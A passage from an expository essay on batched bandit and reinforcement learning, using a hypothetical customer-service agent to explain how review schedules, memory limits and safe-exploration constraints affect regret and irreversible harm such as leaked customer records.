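The coin-tossing argument works because the opponent knows when the batches end. An agent that chooses its review times as it goes does not have to reveal them. Esfandiari and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, of order T/B, for such adaptive schedules.

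In an example with a single change, neither of two options solves any requests at the start. At a random moment, one of them starts to solve every request and does so until the end. The agent can't find out which one until the next review. On average, half a batch remains at that point, and the agent sends half of those requests to the wrong option, so it loses at least a quarter of a batch. That is 250 requests with daily reviews and 50,000 with five equal batches. Adaptive timing doesn't help, because the results before the change don't indicate when it will come.

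For adaptive schedules, regret in the arbitrary setting could therefore lie anywhere between T/B and T/√B. Even at the lower figure, the desk would need at least about 316 batches, or one review every three days, to match the growth rate of regret under constant feedback with ten options.

### A supervisor without a timetable

Some supervisors review the agent's work when they can, and the agent learns of a review only when it happens. Qiao and Wu model this by letting an opponent choose the batch lengths as well as the rewards. They compare an agent that knows all the lengths in advance with one that learns each length only when the batch ends.

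In the arbitrary setting, what matters is the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths,

‖b‖ = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b_B²).

‖b‖ is again √(bT) when the batches are equal, and depends mostly on the longest absences when they are not. A single absence of 100 days in an otherwise daily schedule raises ‖b‖ from 31,600 to about 104,000. In a stable world, a late absence does less damage than an early one, but in an arbitrary world the date makes no difference.

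Qiao and Wu also restrict their agent more than Esfandiari and colleagues do. It must use the same option throughout a batch, so it learns about only one option from each review. This raises the upper bound to about √K × ‖b‖, or 100,000 requests for ten options and daily reviews. Qiao and Wu prove a nearly matching lower bound, provided no single batch is too long. Letting the agent mix options during the day therefore improves the upper bound by a factor of about three on this desk.

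The algorithm is EXP3, a standard method for arbitrary rewards. It gives each option a probability and changes these probabilities at every review. A learning rate determines how strongly it reacts. The best learning rate is inversely proportional to ‖b‖, which an agent with an unpredictable supervisor doesn't know. Qiao and Wu solve this by guessing:

1. The agent chooses at random until the first review. It then guesses that the squared lengths of the coming batches will add up to twice the square of the first.
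2. It runs EXP3 with the learning rate that suits this guess and keeps adding up the squared lengths.
3. When the total reaches the guess, the agent restarts EXP3. Its new guess is twice the total it has just observed.

With daily reviews, the agent restarts after 2 more days, then after 4, 8 and so on. If the supervisor disappears for 100 days, the agent must take the whole absence into account in its next guess. Qiao and Wu study a related problem in which the agent sees how every option would have done. They construct cases where a naive version of the doubling method loses a fixed fraction of all requests, while an agent that knew the schedule would lose only about T^(3/4), or about 31,600 for a million requests.

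With the corrected method, the agent that doesn't know the schedule has regret of the same order as the one that does. An unpredictable supervisor is therefore hardly worse than a predictable one with equally long absences.

For fixed reward distributions, Qiao and Wu use an elimination algorithm similar to BaSE that merges short batches. It drops options only when the current merged batch is at least twice as long as the last one. Under daily reviews, it would make decisions on days 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, using only nine of the 999 reviews. Their bound from the previous section, √(αKT), suits growing schedules but is poor for equal batches. With daily reviews, the first batch alone makes the ratio α equal to 1,000, which gives a bound of 100,000 requests. Qiao and Wu note that the delay results give a bound of about √(KT) + K × b, where b is the length of the longest batch. For the desk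 with daily reviews, this is about 13,000 requests.

### When the best option fails on day 300

Assuming an arbitrary world is too pessimistic for most service desks. A more realistic danger is that the success rates hold steady for a long time and then one of them drops sharply. Suppose A solves 80% of requests through day 300. That night, the company changes its website and the help article that A sends becomes wrong. From day 301, A solves only 40% of requests, while B still solves 79%.

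On the growing schedule, the agent has dropped the eight weaker options by day 263 and is splitting its requests equally between A and B. It does this until the next review, on day 640. For 340 of those days, A solves 39 percentage points fewer of its 500 daily requests than B would, so the desk solves about 66,000 fewer requests in total. At the review, A's average has fallen to about 58%, and the agent drops it.

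The outcome is worse if the agent was already sure that A was best. If B had solved 75% of requests, the agent would have dropped it on day 263 and used only A. Even the review on day 640 would not have helped, because BaSE never returns to an option it has dropped. By day 1,000, the desk would have lost about 245,000 requests.

Daily reviews limit the damage, but how much depends on which results the agent compares. With B at 79%, both options are still in use on day 300. If the agent averages all results since day 1, A's roughly 150,000 good results outweigh the new failures, so the agent takes about 16 days to drop A and loses about 3,100 requests. An agent that looks only at the latest day sees A at 40% and B at 79% on the first evening, after losing about 195 requests. One day's results can reveal a collapse, but they are far too few to distinguish 80% from 79%.

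The agent also has to keep trying options that seem worse. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves a lower bound showing that the less a policy explores, the longer it may stay with a bad option after a change. In Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm, a dropped option therefore keeps at least 1/(2K) of the requests at first, or 5% on the desk. The agent halves that share whenever enough new trials confirm that the option is worse, and doubles it when the results look much better than before. If such surprises continue, or if the options still in regular use no longer perform as their earlier results suggest, the agent switches to an algorithm for arbitrary rewards.

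An agent that gets constant feedback can tolerate occasional changes. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) compares the agent with whichever option is best at each moment, a stricter standard than the best single option. If the best option changes S times, the regret bound is about √(KT(S + 1)), and the agent does not need to know S. For one change on the desk, the bound is about 4,500 requests, ignoring logarithms. Esfandiari and colleagues leave the batched case open, noting only that their T/B lower bound already applies with a single change.

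In real experiments, changes over time can make learning counterproductive. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for adaptive experiments, includes 241 settings from the ASOS Digital Experiments Dataset, with ten batches of 10,000 units at intervals of 12 hours or a day. Standard batched Thompson sampling did much worse in these settings than using all options equally. In a separate field experiment, it did 1.8% worse than equal use, while a variant that accounted for context did 0.5% better.

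This can happen, for example, when an agent uses B more often in a week when all customers are easy. B's average then rises even though B hasn't improved. BaSE avoids this error because it uses all the remaining options equally within each batch, so an easy week raises all their averages. Equal use doesn't give the same protection when only one option changes.

When success rates are stable and reviews are expensive, the growing schedule is a good choice. A supervisor who already checks in daily or weekly has no reason to change, because the extra loss is small and the agent can use whichever reviews it needs.

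If an option may fail without warning, the reviews should come at equal intervals. In the example with a single change at a random moment, the expected loss is proportional to the sum of the squared batch lengths, which for a given number of batches is smallest when they are all the same length. The expected loss is at least 50,000 requests with five equal batches and at least 80,000 with the five batches of the growing schedule, compared with 250 with daily reviews. In a changing world, the supervisor therefore gains much more from reviewing often than from choosing the review dates well.

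## What the agent may learn and change between reviews

A review schedule determines when the service desk's agent can learn from results. During the day, the agent also sees new requests and knows how it handled earlier ones. A company that says it updates its agent "only at reviews" may or may not let the agent use that information. Yu and Oh complain that researchers use the word "batched" for different arrangements, and distinguish late feedback, strict batching and rare updates.

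### A new kind of request at noon

With late feedback, which Yu and Oh call batched feedback, the agent receives the results of all actions in a batch together when the batch ends. This delay does not limit how the agent uses anything else it knows.

Under strict batching, the agent fixes its rule for acting at the start of the batch. The rule can depend on the current request, but not on earlier requests in the batch or how the agent handled them.

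With rare updates, the agent revises its estimate of what works only at a few set times, but in between it may still use information about the requests and its own actions. Updates can be rare even when results arrive promptly. For example, customers may reply within minutes, while the company retrains the agent once a month because each retraining requires merging logs, checking privacy and getting a person's approval.

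Suppose that at noon on day 50 a customer writes about a damaged parcel paid for with a gift card. The agent has handled damaged parcels and gift cards, but never the two together, and four of its options look equally good. By five o'clock, nine more customers have written about the same problem.

| Arrangement | At noon | With the next nine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Late feedback | The agent may use any rule that doesn't need today's results | The same; at six it learns which of the ten replies worked |
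| Strict batching | The agent applies last night's rule, for example by picking one of the four options at random | It picks at random again, whatever it did at noon |
| Rare updates | The agent picks the option it has tried least on similar requests | It moves on to the other options in turn |

If the agent picks at random, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the four options is still untried by evening. An agent that keeps count of its picks tries each option two or three times, so the supervisor can compare all four at six o'clock.

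### BLCE: a frozen estimate and a moving uncertainty

Yu and Oh's algorithm BLCE (Batched-Feedback Linear Contextual Bandit with Elimination) works with rare updates. It represents each pairing of a request and an option as a list x of d numbers, called features, such as the value of the order or whether the parcel was damaged. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights, which are the same for all requests.

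The agent estimates the weights from results, and this estimate changes only at an update. It also keeps a table G of what it has tried. G starts as the identity matrix, and after each action the agent adds xxᵀ to it. The agent's uncertainty about an option with features x is

√(xᵀG⁻¹x).

No reward appears in this formula, so the agent can recalculate the uncertainty after every request without knowing whether any customer was satisfied. In the simplest case, each kind of request has a separate feature for each option, and the formula becomes 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that option on that kind of request since the last update. The uncertainty is 1 before the first trial, 0.5 after three trials and 0.1 after 99. When pairings of request and option share features, a trial of one also reduces the uncertainty about the others. For example, sending a replacement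 for a damaged parcel paid for by credit card also reduces the uncertainty about sending one to a customer who paid by gift card.

BLCE uses the two quantities as follows:

1. Until the first update, the agent picks the most uncertain option for each request.
2. At each update, it fits the weights to the results of the batch that has just ended. It stores this estimate together with G and starts a new G.
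3. For each later request, it goes through the stored estimates in order and discards every option that looks clearly worse than the best. It demands a larger difference if it had little experience with such options when it made the estimate.
4. In the first part of each batch, it picks the most uncertain of the remaining options. In the rest of the batch, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The designer decides where to split the batch.

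The update times are fixed in advance, and the number of updates grows like log log T, as in the simpler problem without features. For a million requests, Yu and Oh's formula gives eight usable updates, one after 232 requests and the others near days 8, 49, 146, 297, 484, 691 and 911.

Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is the smaller of √(dT log K) and d√T, where K is the number of options. No algorithm can improve on this growth rate, even if it updates after every request. With 20 features and ten options, the first expression is about 6,800 requests, but the omitted factors make it useless as a forecast.

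Earlier strictly batched algorithms also need only about log log T updates, but they take a lot of computing time. They can't react to what happens during a batch, so they have to plan their exploration beforehand. Typically, they calculate probabilities for the available options that keep the largest remaining uncertainty as small as possible, a step known as G-optimal design. Yu and Oh timed several algorithms on 10,000 simulated requests, and the table shows the times in seconds, averaged over ten runs.

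| Options | Features | BLCE | BatchLearning (strict) | BatchLinUCB-DG (strict) | RS-OFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.9 | 166 | 291 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 12.8 | 621 | 1,300 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.1 | 46 | 1,032 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.6 | 77 | 2,987 | 0.6 |

In the last row, BLCE takes less than two seconds and the slowest alternative about 50 minutes. RS-OFUL is faster still, but it needs more updates (about d log T) and determines their timing as it runs, so a supervisor can't schedule them in advance. BLCE and a slower variant had the lowest regret in all four settings. However, the simulated requests were independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption of the theory that rarely holds for a service desk.

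### What the supervisor approves in the evening

Under BLCE, the agent's behaviour can change during the day even though it has learned nothing new about what works. Suppose the supervisor approves the estimate at the update on day 49. On day 50, the first customer with a damaged gift-card parcel gets a replacement, the second a credit and the third a help article. If the same three customers had written in in a different order, each might have received something else.

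Larger changes can also happen between updates. If the designer splits every batch in half, the agent explores from day 484 until about day 588, then gives each customer whatever is best according to the latest estimate. Customers may notice a difference that week, even though the last update was more than three months earlier. Strict batching would not prevent this, because a rule fixed in advance can still include a scheduled change.

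The supervisor does have two things to hold on to. The options that survive step 3 depend only on the request and on the stored estimates and tables, all of which stay the same until the next update. The supervisor can therefore find out beforehand everything the agent might do with a damaged gift-card parcel, though not which of these things it will do for a particular customer. (Whether the agent should be free to do all of them unsupervised is a separate decision.)

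BLCE also chooses its actions deterministically, except when breaking ties, so anyone with the stored estimates and a complete log of requests can replay the day and get the same actions. If the log shows an action that the replay doesn't produce, something other than the approved procedure chose it. A strictly batched agent that picks at random is harder to check this way unless it also saves its random numbers.

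A supervisor who wants to know what was approved needs the update rule for the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Testing the agent on a few sample requests in the evening isn't enough, because the agent may answer them differently by the next afternoon.

Yu and Oh relax the usual assumption that all requests are independent draws from one distribution, but their regret guarantee still requires consecutive batches to have the same mix of requests. It also requires that a request not depend on what the agent did earlier in the batch, which fails if a customer gets a useless help article and writes again an hour later.

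### When each action leads to the next situation

Reinforcement learning deals with agents whose actions affect what they face next. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) study how many times such an agent must change its policy to reach a nearly optimal one. In their model, a deployment means that the company releases a policy, which then handles N cases of H steps each without being revised. The model is intended for areas such as medicine and education, where a new strategy must pass internal tests before release but a released one quickly produces a lot of data. Each new deployment therefore needs a review.

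Suppose an insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims between reviews, and each claim takes 100 steps with ten choices at every step. The agent then takes a million actions between reviews, as many as the service desk's agent takes in 1,000 days.

In the hardest example that Huang, Chen and colleagues construct, the steps form the layers of a tree. At each layer, only one of the ten choices keeps the claim open. The other nine lead to dead ends, where the claim is equally likely to turn out well or badly. At the end of the open path, one choice has a slightly better than even chance of a good outcome, and the agent has to find it. Every step before the last gives the same reward, so the agent can't use those rewards to tell which choices are right. It finds out that a choice was right only when the next layer opens.

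An agent that guesses has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past one layer and a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past four. In a deployment of 10,000 claims, it typically finds the next three or four correct choices. After the review, it can go straight to the point it has reached and guess from there. At this rate, it needs 25 to 30 deployments to reach the end. Handling more claims per deployment helps very little, because each additional layer takes ten times as many claims.

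A cleverer method of exploration can't avoid the problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of deployments must exceed

(H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up and d is, in this example, the number of choices at each step. Otherwise, there is a case of this kind in which the agent's final policy misses the best choice with probability at least 1/(2e), or about 18%. For the insurer, NH is 1,000,000 and its logarithm to base 10 is 6, so the bound is 98/12, or about 8.2. Eight deployments are not enough.

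The formula errs in the agent's favor. According to the proof, a single deployment has at most a 1% chance of getting seven layers beyond those already reached. Fourteen deployments of seven layers each would cover 98 layers, so an agent with 14 deployments would need such a gain at least once. Putting these numbers into the proof gives at least a 78% chance that the agent fails even with 14 deployments.

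| Steps per claim | Deployments must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 71.3 |

The service desk, by contrast, needs only about log log T batches because all ten of its options are available from the first request, and the only difficulty is telling their success rates apart. The insurer's agent can't collect any evidence about step 50 until it has learned how to reach it.

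The bound of 8.2 applies when the company can deploy any policy, including one that handles identical claims in different ways. Some supervisors may prefer a deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, because it is easier to check. In the tree, such a policy follows only one path per deployment, however many claims it handles. Huang, Chen and colleagues show that the agent then needs more than (d − 1)(H − 1)/2 deployments, or about 446 for the insurer, to bring its chance of ending up with the wrong policy below 10%. Predictable behaviour between reviews therefore requires many more reviews.

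They also give an algorithm that needs only H deployments, or 100 here. It spends one deployment on each step and uses a mixture of policies to try out everything the agent can reach at that step. But with ten features and 100 steps, their bound on the data required is well over 100 billion claims, even leaving out constants and logarithms, and it rises steeply if some situations are hard to reach.

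Few real cases are as unforgiving as this tree, but some resemble it. Huang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, the patient may drop out, and the doctors learn nothing about the second. They add that the bound can fall if cases begin in a wide enough range of situations. An insurer could arrange this by giving the agent some claims that staff have partly processed.

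The size of the bound also depends on each step having its own rules. If the same rules apply throughout a claim, the bound grows with the smaller of d/4 and H, and with d = 10 it no longer requires even a second deployment. Long cases are a problem when later steps bring situations that the agent can't see early on or work out from earlier ones.

A later paper, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves a similar limit for regret. For regret over n cases to grow like √n, an agent that takes H steps per case and has A actions at each step needs at least about log log n batches, as in bandits, and also at least about H/log_A(n). With 100 steps, ten actions and a million cases, these are roughly 4 and 17, ignoring constants. The proof uses a chain with two states, in which an agent with too few batches almost certainly never reaches the later steps while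 still in the state it needs to learn about. Making some batches longer doesn't help, because in this example a single fixed policy would fail to get that far even if it handled all n cases.

### When the agent's notes do not survive the review

All of these schedules are meant for an agent that keeps what it learned in earlier batches. A company might instead delete the agent's notes every evening, for example because they contain customers' details.

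*Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (a different team), shows why this matters with its limit of about K/W batches, where W is the agent's memory in bits. In the example behind the proof, half of the options solve half of their requests and the other half solve none. To do well, the agent has to act on information about which options are good, and the amount it needs grows in proportion to K. But at most W bits get through each review, or (B − 1) × W bits over B batches.

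If W is zero, nothing gets through, and a thousand reviews help no more than none. In the earlier example with ten options and daily reviews, the agent would then lose about 151,000 requests instead of about 2,500. Even if the agent could use results as they arrived during the day, it would have to start again every morning. In the worst case, it would lose about √(10 × 1,000) = 100 requests a day, or 100,000 in total, ignoring constants.

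Memory here means anything from earlier batches that can affect the next plan, including the agent's own notes, retrained weights, or an instruction from the supervisor. An instruction to use option A carries about three bits of information. From it, the agent learns what to do tomorrow but not whether A won by a wide or narrow margin, so it cannot combine tomorrow's results with the old evidence.

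A small memory is much less harmful than none. Huang, Zhu and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps one leading option and compares it with a few challengers at a time. After each comparison, it forgets the losers' results and moves on to the next group. Its schedule for ten options and a million requests is as follows.

| Challengers compared at once | Batches needed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 22 |
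| 1 | 58 |

A supervisor who checks in daily can easily provide 58 batches, but one who plans only four reviews in 1,000 days can't. The lower bound multiplies K by only about 0.002, so it sets no minimum until there are several thousand options. Its proof also assumes an extremely long horizon.

The agent can keep using what it has learned from customers' messages after the messages are deleted. BLCE must keep its old estimates and tables, because it uses all of them to discard options. With 20 features, each update leaves 20 weights and 210 distinct table entries, so eight updates leave 1,840 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes. Each update's numbers summarize hundreds or thousands of requests.

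The insurer's agent has even less to remember. A record of the correct choice at each of 100 steps takes up about 330 bits. Without this record, the agent has to start guessing from the first step again after every review, and it will almost never get more than a few layers into the tree, however many reviews it has.

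## Why low regret does not rule out irreversible harm

The results on batched bandits suggest an argument for leaving the service desk's agent alone most of the time:

1. With a few well-timed reviews, the agent's regret is close to what it would be with constant feedback.
2. An agent with low regret does little harm.
3. So a few well-timed reviews are enough to keep the agent safe.

The first premise holds if success rates stay fixed, feedback is accurate, the designer knows the horizon and no single action can cause a large loss. The second premise also holds if the worst possible outcome is an unsolved request, because regret then measures the harm directly. The second premise fails if an action can do damage that no later success makes up for.

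### An option that leaks records

Suppose the desk has the same ten options as before. Option A is the best and solves 80% of requests. Option J, one of the seven that solve 60%, emails customers a copy of their full account record. In 1% of cases the email address on file is out of date and a stranger gets the record. Nobody at the company knows this when the agent starts work.

On the five-batch grid, the elimination algorithm BaSE tries each option about 125 times before the first review. The chance of at least one leak in that time is

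1 − 0.99^125 ≈ 72%.

On the three-batch grid, the agent uses J about 268 times before the first review, and the chance rises to 93%.

The first review may leave J in use. J trails the best option by 20 percentage points, and BaSE would drop it at this stage only if it trailed by about 36. In the 28% of runs with no leak by then, the supervisor sees 125 harmless uses and has no reason to ban J. The agent then uses J about 4,300 more times before the second review on day 44, and these uses are expected to cause about 43 leaks.

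The agent still loses about 9,700 requests in a typical run, the same as when every option was harmless, because regret depends only on average rewards and J solves 60% of requests with or without the leaks. J's uses in the first batch add only 25 requests to the total loss.

Low regret can even require the harm. If J solved 82% of requests, it would be the best option, and an agent with low regret would have to use it for almost all customers. Over a million requests, this would cause about 10,000 leaks. An agent that always chose A would have a regret of 20,000 requests.

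### What faster feedback changes

A learner that gets feedback after every request also has to try J. Gao and colleagues cite a standard regret bound for this setting, in which an option with gap Δ adds about log(TΔ²)/Δ to total regret. Dividing by Δ gives how many times the learner uses the option, which for J is about 265, ignoring constants. The chance of a leak in that many uses is 93%. A learner that skipped these trials couldn't tell this desk from one where J is the best option, so it couldn't do well on every desk.

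Faster feedback does help after the first leak. If someone bans J as soon as they learn of a leak, constant feedback limits the damage to one record. With batched feedback, the agent keeps using J until the review, so several leaks can happen before anyone knows about the first.

| Schedule | Uses of J before the first review | Chance of a leak | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reviews | 100 | 63% | 26% |
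| Five batches | 125 | 72% | 36% |
| Three batches | about 268 | 93% | 75% |
| Two batches | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A very short first batch only postpones the first leak. On the geometric grid with six batches, the first review comes after ten requests, when the agent has used J once. But the agent doesn't have enough evidence to drop J for its low success rate until day 10, after about 1,000 uses. The basic problem is that the agent learns by trying things on real customers, and batching makes the consequences worse.

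### Giving the leak a proper score

One could object that the example scores leaks wrongly. If a leak is as bad as a million unsolved requests, the company should subtract a million points for it. J would then lose about 10,000 points per use on average, and regret would reflect the harm.

The first premise now fails because the gap exceeds Gao and colleagues' cap of √K, which is about 3.2 points for ten options. Dividing every score by a million satisfies the cap, but a regret of 1 then equals one leak. A regret of 1,250, which seemed harmless when it meant unsolved requests, would then allow 1,250 leaks.

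The usual standard for good learning has a similar weakness. Theorists generally want regret to be sublinear, which means that the average regret per action goes to zero as the horizon grows. Regret of √T meets this standard, but it allows a total regret of 1,000 over a million requests and a million over a trillion requests, even though the average falls by a factor of 1,000. Plaut and colleagues note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this standard permits any number of mistakes, however costly, as long as the average regret goes to zero.

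### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues therefore replace the sum of rewards with a product. Let μₜ be the chance that the agent's action at time t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T actions without a catastrophe is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product when both face the same situations. On the service desk, a catastrophe is a leak. If the mentor never uses J and no other option can leak, the mentor's product is 1. An agent that has used J 125 times has a product of 0.99^125, or about 0.28, so its regret is already 0.72. Later successes cannot reduce that regret.

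A small average risk per action can add up to a large total risk. If each of a million actions carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. To keep the total risk to 1%, the average risk per action has to be about one in a hundred million.

The standard for success also has to change. Plaut and colleagues require regret to be subconstant, which means that the total regret goes to zero as the horizon grows:

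R_T → 0, whereas sublinear regret only requires R_T / T → 0.

This condition has to hold in the worst case over all environments and mentors the model allows. A geometric mean of the payoffs would not be strict enough, because it controls only the average chance of catastrophe.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that subconstant regret means total regret has to shrink as the planned horizon T gets longer. It does not have to shrink during a run, which would be impossible because an agent can't undo a risk it has already taken. For example, an agent might have a total risk of 1% if it plans for a million actions and 0.001% if it plans for a trillion. When it expects to act for longer, it has to be more careful from the first action.

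The 2025 paper also uses a logarithmic version of regret, which turns the product into a sum. J's 125 uses add about 1.26 to it. This version becomes infinite if an action is certain to cause catastrophe, so the paper has to exclude such actions when using it. A third version adds up the risks to measure the total amount of irreversible damage. For J this gives 1.25, the expected number of leaks. The third version suits a company that can survive several leaks, but the product is more suitable if a single leak would ruin the company.

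Low regret against a mentor only makes an agent about as safe as the mentor. If each of the mentor's actions carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the mentor gets through a million requests without one only 37% of the time. An agent with a regret of 0.01 does so 36% of the time, so it will probably cause a catastrophe despite having learned well. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

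### Heaven or Hell

The product objective defines what a safe learner should achieve, but an agent can't achieve it by trial and error alone. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this in the 2025 paper with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't undo its choice.

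Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B. In one possible world, A leads to Heaven and B to Hell, and in another the outcomes are swapped. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so it picks A with the same probability p. Its chance of ending up in Hell is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so it is at least 50% in one of them. If Hell counts as a catastrophe and the mentor knows the right action, the agent's regret in that world is at least 0.5, however long the horizon is.

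More frequent reviews make no difference here, because even a review right after the first action reveals which world the agent is in too late for the information to be used. Adding a safe third action, such as waiting, lets the agent avoid Hell, but an agent that always waits never reaches Heaven.

Some definitions of regret don't capture this failure because they compare the agent with the best it could do from the state it has reached. In Hell all actions are equally bad, so by this measure the agent performs perfectly from then on. Likewise, an agent running a service desk could have no further regret once all the customers had left after a leak.

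Plaut and colleagues group the ways out of the problem by what they assume:

| Assumption | What it could mean for the service desk |
|---|---|
| The agent can recover from every error | Staff can reverse anything the agent does |
| The agent has prior knowledge | It has a list of dangerous actions, or a policy known to be safe |
| The agent can get outside help | A mentor shows it what to do when it asks |

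Each of these supplies something the agent couldn't safely find out for itself. Plaut and colleagues mention two earlier algorithms that learn unknown safety constraints without outside help, but the agent has to start with a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin, return periodically to its starting state, and observe the safety cost of its actions. A leak violates the second condition because no reset can get the record back from the stranger.

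Having a mentor doesn't guarantee low regret either. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often has a worst-case regret approaching 1, the highest possible value.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Bandit theory has its own way to use prior knowledge. The company may already have a way of handling requests that works reasonably well, and it can require the agent not to do much worse while it learns. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, study a constraint of this kind. If the default action has a known average reward r₀, the agent must satisfy

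expected total reward after t actions ≥ α × t × r₀

at every time t, with a chosen high probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the default's reward that the agent has to maintain.

Suppose the default is C, which solves 70% of requests, and α is 0.95. After 10,000 requests, the agent's expected number of solved requests must be at least 6,650. This lets it experiment, even if that means solving up to 350 fewer requests than C.

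Zhu and Kveton's algorithm SafePE (Safe Phased-Elimination) works in phases:

1. At the start of each phase, the agent decides what share of requests each option will get. It makes the smallest share among the remaining non-default options as large as the constraint allows. To be safe, it assumes the worst success rates that are consistent with the previous phase's results.
2. It uses each option in a single block, starting with the default.
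3. At the end of the phase, it drops any non-default option whose average trails the highest by a set margin. The margin halves from one phase to the next.

In the first phase, the agent knows nothing about the nine other options. Any of them might solve no requests, so the agent can give them only 5% of the requests in total. For a 95% probability of meeting the constraint, the algorithm's formula gives about 20,700 uses of C, followed by about 121 uses of each of the others. Even if all nine failed every time, the agent would still solve 95% as many requests as it would have by using only C.

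J gets 121 uses in this phase, so the chance of a leak is about 70%, compared with 72% before the first review without the constraint. The constraint mainly delays the leak from day 1 to around day 22, after C has built up enough reward to offset the loss from the experiment.

If nobody intervened, SafePE would usually keep J for four phases. By the end of the fourth phase, around day 780, it would have used J about 10,000 times, with roughly 100 leaks. It could have met its reward constraint throughout.

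SafePE is still useful for what Zhu and Kveton designed it to do. They prove that the number of policy updates grows only like K log T, counting every switch from one option to another, while earlier algorithms for this constraint might need about as many updates as there are actions. On the desk, the agent would need new results only about four times, near days 22, 110, 315 and 780. Its regret is at most of the order of

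√(KT) × log(KT/q) + K × log(KT/q) / ((1 − α) × r₀),

where q is the permitted probability of breaking the constraint. The second term is the price of caution. It grows as α approaches 1, because the agent then has very little reward to spare for experiments.

The constraint can also push the agent towards options that staff have good reason to avoid. In an example from Zhu and Kveton, the current policy sends 10%, 30% and 60% of requests to three options. A new policy must earn at least 80% as much reward, whatever the success rates are. Mixing in some random choices raises the rarest option's share to 20.5%. Zhu and Kveton's method raises it to 26%, because the company has the least data about that option. The increase is sensible if staff neglected the option by accident, but dangerous if they used it rarely because it could leak records.

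### A nearly constant loss against the baseline

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) aim for a stricter guarantee in *Prudent-Banker*. They limit the agent's total loss to a nearly constant amount instead of a fixed percentage of the baseline's reward. Their algorithm, also called Prudent-Banker, works even if rewards change arbitrarily and feedback arrives late.

The agent gives a small share of requests to a learning algorithm and follows the baseline for the rest. Suppose the learning algorithm could do worse than the baseline by up to R requests if it handled every request. Prudent-Banker starts by giving it a share of 1/R, so the expected loss is at most one request. Prudent-Banker doubles that share only when the results show that another option has beaten the baseline by a wide enough margin.

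The proof shows that by that point the agent is at least one request ahead of the baseline. In the second phase it risks two requests, and if that phase also ends with a doubling, it gains at least two more. In the third phase it risks four but has already gained at least three, so its total expected loss is still at most one. The same arithmetic applies to every later phase.

Delayed feedback complicates this because missing results can make the baseline look worse than it is. The agent might then give the learning algorithm a larger share too early. Prudent-Banker therefore adds an allowance for missing results to the margin it requires. The allowance depends on the total delay D, the sum of all the waiting times, which is unknown in advance. The agent starts with a low estimate of D and restarts with a higher one whenever the delays exceed it.

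Each restart can add about one lost request. Hu and colleagues prove that regret against the baseline is constant without delays and at most of order 1 + log D with delays, though they call it constant in both cases in their abstract. With daily reviews, D is about 500 million, and the proof limits the expected loss to about 30 requests out of a million.

On a desk of this size, though, the agent would achieve that mostly by not learning. If the baseline gives each option at least 1% of requests, the allowance for missing results is so large that a million requests would almost never give the agent enough evidence to move away from the baseline.

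The baseline itself has to use every option, which is a more serious problem for safety. Hu and colleagues assume the baseline gives each option at least a share δ of requests. They cite Lattimore's proof that an agent with constant regret against a single fixed option can have regret proportional to T against the others. Such an agent has to use the fixed option almost all the time, so it can't find out whether another option has become better.

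That assumption rules out a baseline that never uses J. If δ is one in a thousand, following the baseline for a million requests means using J at least 1,000 times, and a leak is almost certain. To keep the chance of a leak to about 1%, the baseline could use J only about once, so δ would have to be one in a million. But without delays, Prudent-Banker's regret against the best option is of order √(T/δ), ignoring logarithms. With δ that small, this is a million requests, so the bound would no longer exclude an agent that failed every customer. Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate, apart from logarithms and smaller terms, so a better algorithm couldn't avoid the trade-off in general.

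The Prudent-Banker simulations have the same feature. They used 50,000 actions and 100 options, with no delay, moderate random delays, or delays that were occasionally very long. The baseline mostly used the option that was best in hindsight and used each of the others for one action in a thousand. Prudent-Banker's losses stayed close to or below the baseline's in all three conditions. But if one of the other options had been like J, the baseline alone would have used it about 50 times, with a 39% chance of a leak.

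SafePE and Prudent-Banker protect the company's accumulated reward, so they are useful when the worry is that an experiment will reduce solved requests or revenue too much. Neither limits the harm a single action can do, and either guarantee could still hold on a day when the company leaked a customer's record.

Applying the baseline constraint to leaks instead of solved requests would require the agent to leak no more often than C. If C never leaks, the agent couldn't try any option whose risk it doesn't know. It would face the same choice as in Heaven or Hell, which only outside information can settle. If staff discovered the outdated addresses beforehand and removed J, the agent could learn about the other nine options with four reviews, and its mistakes would only leave requests unsolved.

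## How often to review, and what the agent may do meanwhile

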